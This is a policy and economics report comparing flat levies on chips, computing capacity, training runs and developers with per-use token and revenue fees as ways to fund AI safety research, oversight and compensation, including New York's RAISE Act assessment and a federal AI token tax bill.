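# Flat levies and per-use fees as ways to pay for AI safety

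## What the charges would fund, and the two ways of charging

Some of the harm from AI models falls on people who neither build them nor pay for them. Work that might reduce this harm, such as safety research and government testing, earns little for whoever does it. Legislators and economists have proposed many charges on the AI industry, and two kinds are natural candidates for funding this work. A flat levy is a fixed charge per chip, unit of computing capacity or developer. A per-use fee is a charge for what people do with a model, often based on the number of tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that models process and providers bill for.

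### Why firms left alone underpay for safety

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in its price. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of someone who uses an AI system to make non-consensual intimate imagery. The price the user pays covers the company's computers and staff, but not the psychological and social harm to the person depicted. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) recounts how the economist Arthur Pigou described this kind of problem in 1920 and argued that a tax could correct it. Ideally, the tax equals the extra harm that one more unit of the activity does, but Faivre and Cen concede that governments often cannot estimate that harm.

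A public good is something that many people can use at once without using it up, and that its maker cannot easily keep from those who have not paid. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) gives the example of a published test of what AI models can do. One laboratory's use of the test leaves it intact for the next, and regulators, corporate buyers and the public all rely on the scores without paying the group that wrote the questions. That group therefore collects only a fraction of the test's value and stops investing too soon. The shortfall grows as models improve, because the replacement questions have to be harder and the group still collects only a fraction of their value.

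Safety research probably has the same character. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues this on the grounds that exploratory research has heavy upfront costs and its results spill over to rivals. But nobody knows how much of the safety work ahead is exploratory and how much is ordinary engineering, which firms have better reasons to pay for themselves.

Competition also discourages spending on safety, because a developer that holds back a model for more tests risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms also have less reason to spend when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence yet on how well these work over time.

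The shortfall can appear even when accidents hurt the industry itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run a booking chatbot. The agencies lose reputation or pay fines when the chatbot misbehaves, and both they and the provider can pay for safety training. Competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider may spend too little, because the access fees it negotiates give it only part of what its safety work is worth to its customers. This is a reason to consider developers first when deciding who should pay, though the model covers errors such as toxic replies and bad advice, not catastrophes.

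A charge can address an externality just by making harmful use more expensive, because people then do less of it, even if the government never spends the revenue. When a charge pays for a public good, the benefit comes from spending the revenue, and the higher price is a side effect that the designer would rather avoid. The choice between flat levies and per-use fees depends largely on which of these purposes the charge serves.

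### Three uses for the money

Money for AI safety could fund research into making models safe, public oversight of AI companies, and compensation for people hurt by AI incidents. These uses need very different cash flows.

Research and oversight need money every year for salaries and machines. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger American testing centre. It recommends a multi-year appropriation with its own budget line, because the centre would compete with AI companies for staff and highly secure computing facilities take a long time to build. Research and oversight also overlap. Under its plan, 40 to 60 percent of the centre's staff would work on technical research and 25 to 35 percent on security operations, including red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

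Compensation for serious incidents costs little or nothing for years, then requires a very large sum at once. Suppose a fund collects $100 million a year and an incident does $5 billion of damage at the end of its third year. The fund would have $300 million, enough to pay six cents on each dollar of harm. To pay the rest, it would need insurance, the power to borrow, or the right to bill the industry afterwards, none of which a research budget requires. Other harms, such as fake intimate images, would bring a steady stream of smaller claims, which an annual income could cover.

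### How much money

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the American body that tests advanced models. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The same bill provided up to $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement as a whole, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

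Nobody in Washington seems sure how much money the centre needs. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, saying it was not yet possible to know exactly how much the centre needs. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration's 2027 request would raise the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, which shows how quickly annual appropriations can change.

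The Federation of American Scientists memo estimates that an enlarged centre would cost $67 to $155 million a year, plus $155 to $275 million to set up. The annual cost is roughly seven to fifteen times the present budget. The memo proposes funding the centre through new appropriations, not a charge on the industry. Even the highest annual figure is about a fifth of one percent of the $75 billion in federal tax breaks that *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) counts for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia in 2025. A charge that funded only oversight could be set so low that its form would hardly affect prices or output.

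Economists who study catastrophic risk arrive at sums of another order. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the values that American agencies already put on a life, about $10 million. The core of the argument fits on one line:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income worth spending to cut the risk, η is the percentage fall in risk from one percent more spending, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones uses deliberately low values of 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 for V, which multiply to 1.8 percent of GDP. In the full model, which makes somewhat different assumptions about how well spending works, the best share is 15.8 percent a year for a decade at the baseline and 8.3 percent if the risk is half as large. These estimates place no value on future generations.

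The result is much less certain than those figures suggest. Jones ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, and the best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. The best share was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in a third of them. In the model, spending is not worthwhile when the first dollar saves less than a dollar's worth of expected life. At the baseline, that dollar saves about three dollars' worth, but if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it saves about thirty cents' worth. The estimate therefore depends on the size of the risk and how much spending reduces it, and there are no good measurements of either.

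One percent of GDP is about $850 a year for each American, while CAISI's appropriation is about three cents. The comparison overstates the gap a little, because Jones's figure covers all efforts to reduce the risk, including companies' own spending.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, go further and find that at a risk of about 1 percent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year. Their comparison assumes that the payment buys complete safety, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on what safety is worth than as a budget. They put actual spending on safety and alignment research at close to zero percent of world GDP. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise finds that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety work, and calls for more public and private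 money.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers who should give up compute (computing power) for safety research. Gan models a laboratory that devotes half of its compute to making models more capable, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research. Extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two uses. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get now, while taking it from capability research delays the benefits they would get from a finished system. Under Gan's baseline numbers, taking it from capability research does less harm if customers would get less than 63.5 percent of the compute once development reached its endpoint. One leading laboratory's 2026 accounts show at least 73 percent of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that, for a laboratory that spends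 so much on research, slowing that research does less harm than taking compute from customers, even when every freed chip could go straight to serving them.

Gan also finds that safety compute helps most when it is used early, because what researchers learn early reduces every later danger. Front-loading safety research at customers' expense lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent in one scenario, and from 25 percent to 14 percent in another. The starting probabilities are assumptions, not forecasts. The timing result suggests that safety research needs reliable funding, though not necessarily a constant amount.

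### The two ways of charging

A flat levy, or blanket levy, is a charge on a chip, a unit of computing capacity or a developer. The charge does not depend on use. A per-use fee is a charge on measured use, such as tokens, calls to a model or revenue from a model. The distinction comes from music copyright, where a blanket licence lets a broadcaster play a whole catalogue for one payment, while other licences charge by use.

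Either kind needs a base, which is the thing counted to work out what is owed, and a rate, which can be specific (a fixed sum per unit) or a percentage of the price. You can't always tell which from a charge's name. The token tax in *Position* (2026), a paper on token taxes and AI's economic risks, is a percentage. At a rate of 10 percent, a provider that bills $1 for tokens owes the government 10 cents.

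Tsoy shows that business customers produce less when the model provider charges them by the token, because each extra unit of output costs them more. A fixed subscription on top of the cost of running the model doesn't change their production decisions. Public finance distinguishes between marginal and lump-sum taxes in the same way.

In an invented example based on Tsoy's model, two rival firms sell moderately similar products, and their safety spending is fixed. Each firm's best output per customer is (1 − c) / 2.5, where c is its cost per unit and 1 is the most anyone would pay for a first unit. At a cost of 0.40, each firm makes 0.24 units. A charge of 0.10 per unit cuts that to 0.20, a sixth less, and collects 0.02 from each firm. A flat charge of 0.02 collects the same money and leaves output at 0.24.

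Real levies are less flat than this. A chip levy is the same whatever the chip is used for, but a company that needs more chips pays more, so the levy still raises the cost of growing. Only a fixed sum per developer comes close to the textbook lump-sum tax, and even that can drive a small developer out of business.

Flat levies and per-use fees also reach different activities. A fee on tokens falls on inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, and spares training and research. *Position* counts this as an advantage because the tax then does little to discourage investment in AI development. Gan's results suggest the opposite: if taking resources for safety from capability research sacrifices less than taking them from inference, a charge that spares research takes them where the sacrifice is greater. Gan's regulator sets shares of compute directly instead of levying a tax,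 so applying the results to a tax is an extrapolation. But anyone who thinks the main danger lies in developing new models has reason to hesitate over a charge on inference alone.

A licence differs from either charge because it is a permission, which an authority can refuse or attach conditions to, and it may or may not have a price. A fee is only a price, so anyone who pays it may carry on. Faivre and Cen list this among the standard objections to taxation, since a firm can treat the tax as a cost of business and continue the harmful conduct for as long as it stays profitable. In music, licences and fees usually come together because the payment buys the permission. In AI, a government could require a free licence to release a model, or tax every token without forbidding anything.

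| Instrument | What the authority counts | Who pays first | Kind | Does heavier use cost more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip levy | Chips sold or imported | Data centre operators, chip importers | Blanket levy | Only if the payer needs more chips |
| Developer assessment | Developers, sometimes by size | AI developers | Blanket levy | No, except through size |
| Token tax | Tokens, or their billed price | Model providers | Per-use fee | Yes |
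| Revenue share | Sales of AI services | AI companies | Per-use fee | Yes, unless customers pay a flat subscription |
| Release licence | Nothing; it judges the model | Developers, if there is a price | Licence | No |

New York's RAISE Act provides for a developer assessment, and legislators have included token taxes in bills. The revenue share is the hardest to classify as flat or per-use. A subscriber who pays $20 a month generates the same revenue whether they ask ten questions or ten thousand, so a share of that revenue works like a flat charge on each subscriber.

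### Where the 2026 proposals would send the money

Most AI tax proposals of 2026 would spend the money on displaced workers or put it into general budgets. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would levy a one-time tax, paid in company stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would support workers, infrastructure and environmental repair, and Senator Elizabeth Warren's call for an AI tax focuses on data centres' energy use. Ramzanali sets out similar aims for 34 possible taxes: public revenue, a fair share from the companies, relief for communities near data centres, and fewer layoffs. Voters seem to want this too. In a June 2026 poll that Ramzanali cites, 69 percent of working-class voters backed taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI to fund worker support.

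Safety is a minor part of this debate. Faivre and Cen give the funding of AI oversight as one of three reasons to tax the industry, and Jones closes by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research but doesn't answer. Because the political case for these charges was mostly made with other spending in mind, the case for a safety charge has to rest on how the charges work, including where the money goes. Unless a statute earmarks the revenue for a stated purpose, the government can spend it on anything, and oversight and victims may get none of it. American fuel taxes, by contrast, go to the Highway Trust Fund, the main source of federal money for roads.

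## Flat levies on chips, computing power and developers

An AI model's supply chain starts with chips. Data centres house the chips, a training run on them produces the model, and a developer sells it. A government could collect a flat levy at any of these points. It would have to decide who files the return, what they count, when they pay and what they can lawfully do to pay less.

Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) called most proposals extremely vague. It quoted Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, who doubts that anyone can define one token or one robot and warned that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble." Flat levies mostly avoid this problem because chips, kilowatt-hours and companies are easy to count.

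### Chips

A government can charge a levy on a chip when it enters the country, when someone buys it or when it leaves. For an import, the importer files the customs entry and normally deposits the duty within ten working days of the goods' release. For a domestic sale, the seller adds the tax to the invoice and passes it to the state. Ramzanali lists a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips.

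Oversight costs little compared with the hardware. If an AI chip costs $30,000 and the levy covers five million chips a year, a charge of $20 per chip would add less than 0.1% to the price and raise $100 million a year. That amount is within the Federation of American Scientists' range for running a larger testing centre.

The American government has charged companies for selling certain AI chips to China since 2025, though not to pay for safety. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales in return for export licences. The agreement's legal basis was weak, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the main export control statute forbids fees for licence applications. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received 25 percent.

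The administration then moved the charge to imports. In January 2026 Trump put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. Chips made in Taiwan for Chinese buyers had to pass through the United States for testing, so they owed the tariff. Chips for American data centres were exempt. Tariff revenue goes to the Treasury, and Trump's order reserved none of it for AI safety. A safety levy with the same exemption would have almost nothing to tax, since American data centres are the main buyers it would need to reach.

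How buyers can reduce what they owe depends on how the levy is calculated. If it is a fixed sum per chip, they owe less by buying fewer, more powerful chips, and manufacturers can help by putting two processors in one package. A levy set as a percentage of the price removes that advantage but favours companies that design their own chips. If a chip costs $8,000 to make and sells for $30,000, a 10 percent levy comes to $3,000 for a company that buys the chip from its designer, but $800 for a company that designed it and pays only the manufacturer. A levy on rated computing speed would treat both companies alike, but the tax office would have to define and update the measure of speed.

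A charge at the point of sale also misses every chip that is already installed. Buyers can stock up before it starts, and revenue then rises and falls with the industry's chip purchases, while the costs of research and oversight are steady. An annual charge on chips in service would raise steadier revenue, but the government would need a register of who holds them.

### Computing capacity and electricity

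A "compute tax" can mean a charge on installed capacity, on rented computing time or on the electricity the machines use. Ramzanali sets out ten possible data centre taxes, which would fall on operators, owners, investors and cloud providers. Some differ mainly in timing. The operator would pay a sales tax once, when it buys the equipment, and a property tax every year on the value of the site. A cloud provider would pay a cloud computing tax as it rented out machines.

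One advantage of a capacity levy over the corporate income tax is that companies owe it whether or not they make a profit. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. These companies rent much of their computing power, so a cloud provider would often file the return for a capacity levy.

Many governments currently give tax breaks for AI infrastructure instead. Ramzanali argues that sales tax exemptions, property tax abatements and fast write-offs for equipment help to fund the AI boom. In a state with a 6 percent sales tax, an exemption saves the buyer of a $30,000 chip $1,800. If the state then charged a safety levy of $500 per chip, the buyer would still pay $1,300 less than with the sales tax and no levy. Ending the exemption would raise more money than the levy and need no new tax return.

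Senator Elizabeth Warren's AI tax would be levied on electricity. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that she proposed it in May 2026 as an excise tax, along with a wealth tax and a corporate minimum tax. She would spend the money on health care, jobs and education.

Electricity is an attractive tax base because utilities already meter it and bill for it. They could add the tax to those bills and pass the money on. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. At a hypothetical rate of one cent per kilowatt-hour, it would owe $8.76 million, and twelve such sites would owe about $105 million.

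Electricity use is a rough measure of computing power. The meter also records cooling and lighting, and many data centres run email, video and payroll systems alongside AI. Newer chips also do more computation per kilowatt-hour. If efficiency doubled, the tax on each operation would halve unless legislators doubled the rate. An operator can therefore cut its tax bill by installing better cooling or newer chips without training or running any less AI. That helps if the aim is to protect the grid, but it does nothing for safety.

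An operator could also generate its own power on site, which would go unmetered unless the law required a meter besides the utility's. Or it could build abroad. Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that if you tax AI, "it goes elsewhere".

An electricity tax charges the same rate for harmful and harmless tasks, but it is less flat than a chip levy because a data centre pays more the harder its machines work. The owner of an idle chip owes little electricity tax but would have paid a purchase levy in full.

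### Training runs

Levies on chips and electricity apply to both the development and the use of AI models, while a charge on training runs applies only to development. The developer would have to file the return, because only the developer knows how large the run was. A typical design exempts runs below a threshold and charges larger runs more as their size increases.

A data tax that came out of an AI governance hackathon follows this pattern. Its designers wanted mainly to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, and suggested spending the revenue on safety research or social programmes. In its simplest version, the tax on a training run is:

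Tax = Φ(P, D₂) − Φ(P, D₁)

Φ(P, D) = P × D × γ − E, or zero if that is negative

P is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. D₁ is the number of bytes of data the model had trained on before this run, and D₂ is the total afterwards. The price γ is in dollars per parameter per byte and can differ between text, images and other data. E is an exemption that spares small models.

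The designers multiplied data by parameters because a charge on data alone would also fall on harmless work. Counting the most common English words across the whole internet, for example, would process a huge amount of text without creating a dangerous model. A tax on parameters times data is also close to a tax on training compute, because a common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token it reads.

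To set the price γ, the designers aimed for a tax of $1 billion on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, the figures usually given for OpenAI's GPT-3. With no exemption, γ comes to 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars. At that price, the tax on a skin cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would be 73 cents.

The formula subtracts tax already charged, so that a developer who trains a model in stages owes the same total as one who trains it in a single run. If a full run would owe $1 billion before an exemption of $100 million, the tax is $900 million. A developer who trains on half the data first owes $400 million at that point, and after the second half owes $900 million less the $400 million already charged. But a developer who trains in ten stages and passes each one off as a new model owes nothing, because each stage comes to $100 million and the exemption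 cancels it.

The scheme therefore depends on records. Its designers would have developers label each model with the data used to train it and keep processor logs for inspectors for at least a year. They also argued that, because the tax rises in proportion to data, an office could charge for the new data at each stage, but this works only if there is no exemption.

They considered a steeper curve that would spare small models more completely, but it would need an accurate guess about which size is dangerous. Suppose the tax on a dangerous model is $1 trillion, and researchers then find a way to build an equally capable model with half the parameters. A proportional tax would fall to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive, while a tax on a very steep curve could fall to $1 million.

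The definition of data matters even more than the shape of the curve. The 45 terabytes in the example is the size of GPT-3's main web source before OpenAI filtered it down to about 570 gigabytes. If the tax office counted only the filtered text, the $1 billion bill would drop to about $13 million. Developers also do a growing part of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks. This can use enormous computing power but very little collected data. A levy on operations would cover it, but the tax office would need access to the developer's computing records.

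A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training runs grow. GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train, about 1/300 of the number at which New York's law now applies. One critic of the data tax proposed a moving threshold, for example 30 percent of the size of the largest existing model, so that only developers near the frontier would pay. However, a developer's liability would then depend on what its rivals had built.

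The data tax would be a bad source of income at the rate its designers chose. They estimate that the $1 billion charge is about 200 times the cost of the training run, and very few developers would go ahead at that price. A government that wanted revenue would have to charge far less. A 1 percent levy on ten training runs a year, each costing $1 billion, would raise $100 million. Even then, the income would vary from year to year, depending on when the handful of companies that train the largest models chose to do so.

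### Developers: New York's RAISE Act

New York has enacted a levy on developers as part of a safety law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The act requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all developers of frontier models to report serious incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

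Under the text of the amendments, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a company must pay if it meets two tests. It must have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It and its affiliates must also have had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version defined large developers by compute instead of revenue, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

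The revenue test counts sales across the whole corporate group, including affiliates, so a company can't avoid paying by splitting off a subsidiary. An online retailer with sales above $500 million has to pay if it trains one model above the compute threshold, while a start-up that trains a larger model with investors' money doesn't have to pay until its sales pass that amount. Universities and colleges in the state are exempt for academic research.

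Section 1428 bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid the levy, which is its share of the costs. The statement covers the company's names, its main address and New York offices, its significant owners and three contact people. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. This registration duty resembles a licence because operating without registering is unlawful, but the act does not make filing depend on whether the state considers the model safe.

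The state will divide the operating expenses of administering the act among large developers in "pro rata shares". The act sets no formula for the shares, no payment date and no upper limit. It does not require the disclosure statement to include revenue, compute or use, but the state office that receives the statements may demand further information and write its own rules.

The Department of Financial Services, which will bill the developers, already bills other industries. It charges insurers for the costs of regulating them in proportion to the premiums they collected in New York in an earlier calendar year, under a statute reproduced by Counsel Stack. It bills banks in instalments based on its estimated budget, then adjusts the total to match actual spending, according to Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*. A bank that the department regulates for any part of a quarter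 pays for the whole quarter. A similar rule, also on Justia, requires another group of licensees to pay within 30 days of the bill. The department also proposed billing cryptocurrency companies regularly, with larger companies paying more, according to Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense*.

If the department follows these precedents, AI developers will probably pay in instalments with a correction at the end, and larger developers will pay more. It is unclear how the department will measure size. In the invented example below, the office costs $6 million a year and three developers share the cost.

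| Developer | Revenue | Training compute (operations) | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Shares by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | 3 × 10²⁷ | $2.0 million | $3.6 million | $1.8 million |
| B | $30 billion | 6 × 10²⁷ | $2.0 million | $1.8 million | $3.6 million |
| C | $10 billion | 1 × 10²⁷ | $2.0 million | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |

If developers pay equal shares, A's bill doesn't depend on what it sells or trains, so the assessment is a lump sum. If shares are based on revenue, another $1 billion of sales would add about $24,000 to A's bill, or 0.0024 percent of those sales. That is too little to change any company's plans, so the choice of measure affects only how the developers split a small bill.

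Under cost sharing, the office's costs determine the total, so if one developer avoids the charge, the others make up the difference. With a fixed-rate tax, the government would lose the money. If C stopped operating in New York, A and B would pay $3 million each under equal shares, or A would pay $4 million and B $2 million if shares were based on revenue. Each developer therefore has some reason to want its rivals on the register, which the state must publish.

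The penalties for failing to file are modest. After notice and a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than a tenth of one percent of revenue for the smallest company covered. The office can also charge an amount equal to the assessments owed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads this as recovery of the unpaid sum, in which case a company that files on time but pays late would owe roughly what it owed before. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the listed grounds concern documents, statements, incident reports and a company's compliance with its own safety plan, not unpaid assessments.

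The money will go to a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Its job is wider than AI, and the department's acting head, Asrow (2026), described it to legislators in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* as a central authority for digital safety and technology governance.

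The department will therefore have to work out which of DIGIT's costs belong to the RAISE Act. Insurers pay only for expenses "solely attributable" to regulating them, but AI developers must cover "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the act, so the department has more room to bill them for shared managers, rent and software. It is less clear whether developers must also pay for the attorney general's new AI enforcement unit, which is outside the department and will enforce other AI laws too.

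The assessment covers only the cost of administering the act, so it can't pay for much of what advocates of safety funding want. DIGIT must receive and review incident reports, handle confidential risk summaries, keep the register and publish an annual report from 2028, but the act doesn't require it to test models. The assessment would also raise nothing for independent research or for victims. To fund these the same way, legislators would have to add them to the list of expenses that developers share.

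Few close parallels exist so far. California's frontier AI law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but has no such filing requirement, according to Morrison Foerster. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would also collect from AI companies, but as of May 2026 he had not specified the amount or decided whether the contribution would be a tax, according to Bloomberg Government. New York's version may not last, because a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine regards the RAISE Act as a prime target.

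## Fees charged on each use of a model

New York will divide one office's costs among a few large developers, and their customers' use of the models won't change the total. A per-use fee depends on that use, so the government needs a record of it. AI companies already keep one. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, pointed out in an op-ed calling for an AI tax that they need it to bill their largest customers.

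### From a prompt to an invoice

Suppose a law firm uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check a contract. Software called a tokeniser cuts the lawyer's question and the contract into tokens, which the model reads along with the earlier part of the conversation. OpenAI has stored that earlier part, so it charges less for it, as "cached input". The model then runs three web searches, reads the results and writes an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the token prices, and OpenAI's rate card for corporate customers adds a fee for each search. With quantities invented for this example, the bill comes to 49 cents.

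| Item | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 12,000 | $10 per million | 12 cents |
| Cached input tokens | 40,000 | $1 per million | 4 cents |
| Output tokens | 6,000 | $50 per million | 30 cents |
| Web searches | 3 | $10 per thousand | 3 cents |
| Total | | | 49 cents |

A government could charge a fee per token, a fee per call to the model, or a percentage of revenue. On a request that uses about 58,000 tokens and costs the customer 49 cents, a fee of 50 cents per million tokens would be 2.9 cents, and a fee of 3 percent of revenue would be about 1.5 cents.

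The number of tokens is a poor guide to the price. Cached input makes up 69 percent of the tokens in this example but 8 percent of the bill. OpenAI also halves its token prices for customers who can wait for answers and doubles them for customers who want a faster mode, so the price of the law firm's 58,000 tokens would depend on how quickly it wanted the answer.

Calls are the easiest to count, but they vary in cost even more than tokens do. One request to GPT-6 Astra can hold 922,000 input tokens, which cost more than $18 to read because OpenAI doubles the input price of very long prompts. A short question to GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model on the price list, costs about a sixtieth of a cent. A fee of one cent per call would be negligible for the long request but make the short question about 60 times as expensive. Developers could also combine several small calls into one to reduce the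 fee.

The law firm may not buy the model directly from OpenAI. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same model on Amazon's cloud, for 10 percent more if the customer wants the processing kept in one region. A software company could buy the model there and use it to sell the firm a contract checker. If the company pays $1 for the model's work and charges $3 for the product, a 10 percent tax on both sales comes to 40 cents. A company that had trained its own model and sold the same product would owe 30 cents. Sales taxes avoid this double taxation by exempting goods that a business buys to resell, and value added taxes let the business reclaim the tax it paid on its purchases.

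### A surcharge at the point of sale

*Position*, by Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, proposes a percentage token tax that applies only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. The cloud company that runs the provider's model would count the tokens, calculate the tax and report it to the government. Providers with revenue below a threshold would owe nothing. Rates would differ between families of models, because the number of tokens in a sentence depends on the language and the tokeniser.

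Irwin and colleagues present a token tax as a better kind of robot tax. A robot tax aims to tax automated work about as heavily as human work, since an employer pays payroll tax on a worker and none on a machine. One version charges a company when automation leads to layoffs, but the tax office must then find out why each job disappeared. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, give the example of a law firm that adopts AI tools and hires fewer new associates without laying anyone off. They also ask how such a tax would treat a new company that used machines from the start. A token tax avoids both questions because the provider counts tokens regardless of what they are used for.

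Raising the corporation tax is another option, but multinational companies can book their profits in low-tax countries. Irwin and colleagues propose collecting the token tax in the customer's country. If someone in Argentina pays an American company for answers computed in Ireland, Argentina would collect the tax. Countries without large AI companies would share in the revenue, and a provider couldn't cut its tax bill by moving its data centres. The United States has threatened tariffs on countries that tax American digital services in a similar way, so the Oxford researchers suggest that groups of countries adopt the tax together.

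The researchers rate seven possible taxes on whether each follows use, how easily governments could audit it and how much it would threaten innovation. Only the token tax gets the best mark on all three. These marks are the researchers' own judgements, and the one for auditing looks generous, since they concede that checking token counts from outside is an unsolved problem. Inspecting the provider's own systems is therefore the only reliable check today.

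The exemption for business purchases also weakens the comparison with robot taxes. A company that replaces its call centre staff with AI agents would pay no token tax on those agents, so the tax would barely reduce its incentive to replace the staff. The exemption makes sense in an efficient consumption tax, but it leaves untaxed much of the activity that made people want a robot tax.

The main alternative to a token tax is a tax on computing operations. *Position* gives the example of a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. If the provider finds a way to do this with half the operations, a tax on operations falls by half, even though the website is worth as much as before. A token tax stays the same if it is a fixed sum per token. But *Position* proposes a percentage of the price, so its tax would also halve if the provider passed on the savings by halving the price.

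They would also be willing to delay the tax until AI begins to transform economic growth, to address fears that it would slow the spread of a useful technology. Waiting might suit a tax meant to replace lost income tax, but it would be a poor plan for funding safety research, which Gan found does the most good early.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

On 6 August 2026 Casar introduced a bill to tax AI by use, with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), gives its number as H.R. 10044 and shows that the House referred it to its education and tax committees. The charge is an annual excise tax on companies that develop, modify or sell access to certain foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run. This is how it works, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and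 Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation:

Tax = the larger of 2% × V and 3% × R

V is the fair market value of the tokens the company processed during the year. R is what it received for AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies. The 2 and 3 percent rates apply while unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, is at or below 5 percent. Both rates rise if unemployment goes above that level. The bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses. Its sponsors call the payers "big AI companies" in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, but don't say how large a company must be to owe the tax.

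Casar explained the reason for the double calculation in a New York Times interview, which TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax* reproduces. Companies currently sell AI by the token, but they could game a token tax by changing what counts as a token. Taxing the higher of the two amounts is meant to prevent that.

Companies would usually pay the revenue-based amount, because its rate is higher. A company that sells $10 billion of tokens at market price would owe $200 million based on token value and $300 million based on revenue, so it would pay $300 million. The token-based amount is larger only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen to a company that serves millions of free users or sells subscriptions to very heavy ones. If such a company had $10 billion in revenue but processed tokens worth $20 billion, it would owe $400 million.

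The token measure is therefore useful, though not quite in the way Casar described. If a company made its tokens twice as long, so that it counted half as many, and doubled the price of each, their total market value would not change, and neither would its tax. Changing the definition is a serious threat to a fixed sum per token, but not to a tax on value. The token measure is useful because it covers use that brings in little or no money. Its weak point is the "fair market value" of tokens that nobody bought, which the Treasury would have to define.

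Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have no seller to tax. Under the bill, a company that runs one pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs. Someone then has to decide why those costs fell, which is the difficulty a token tax was supposed to remove.

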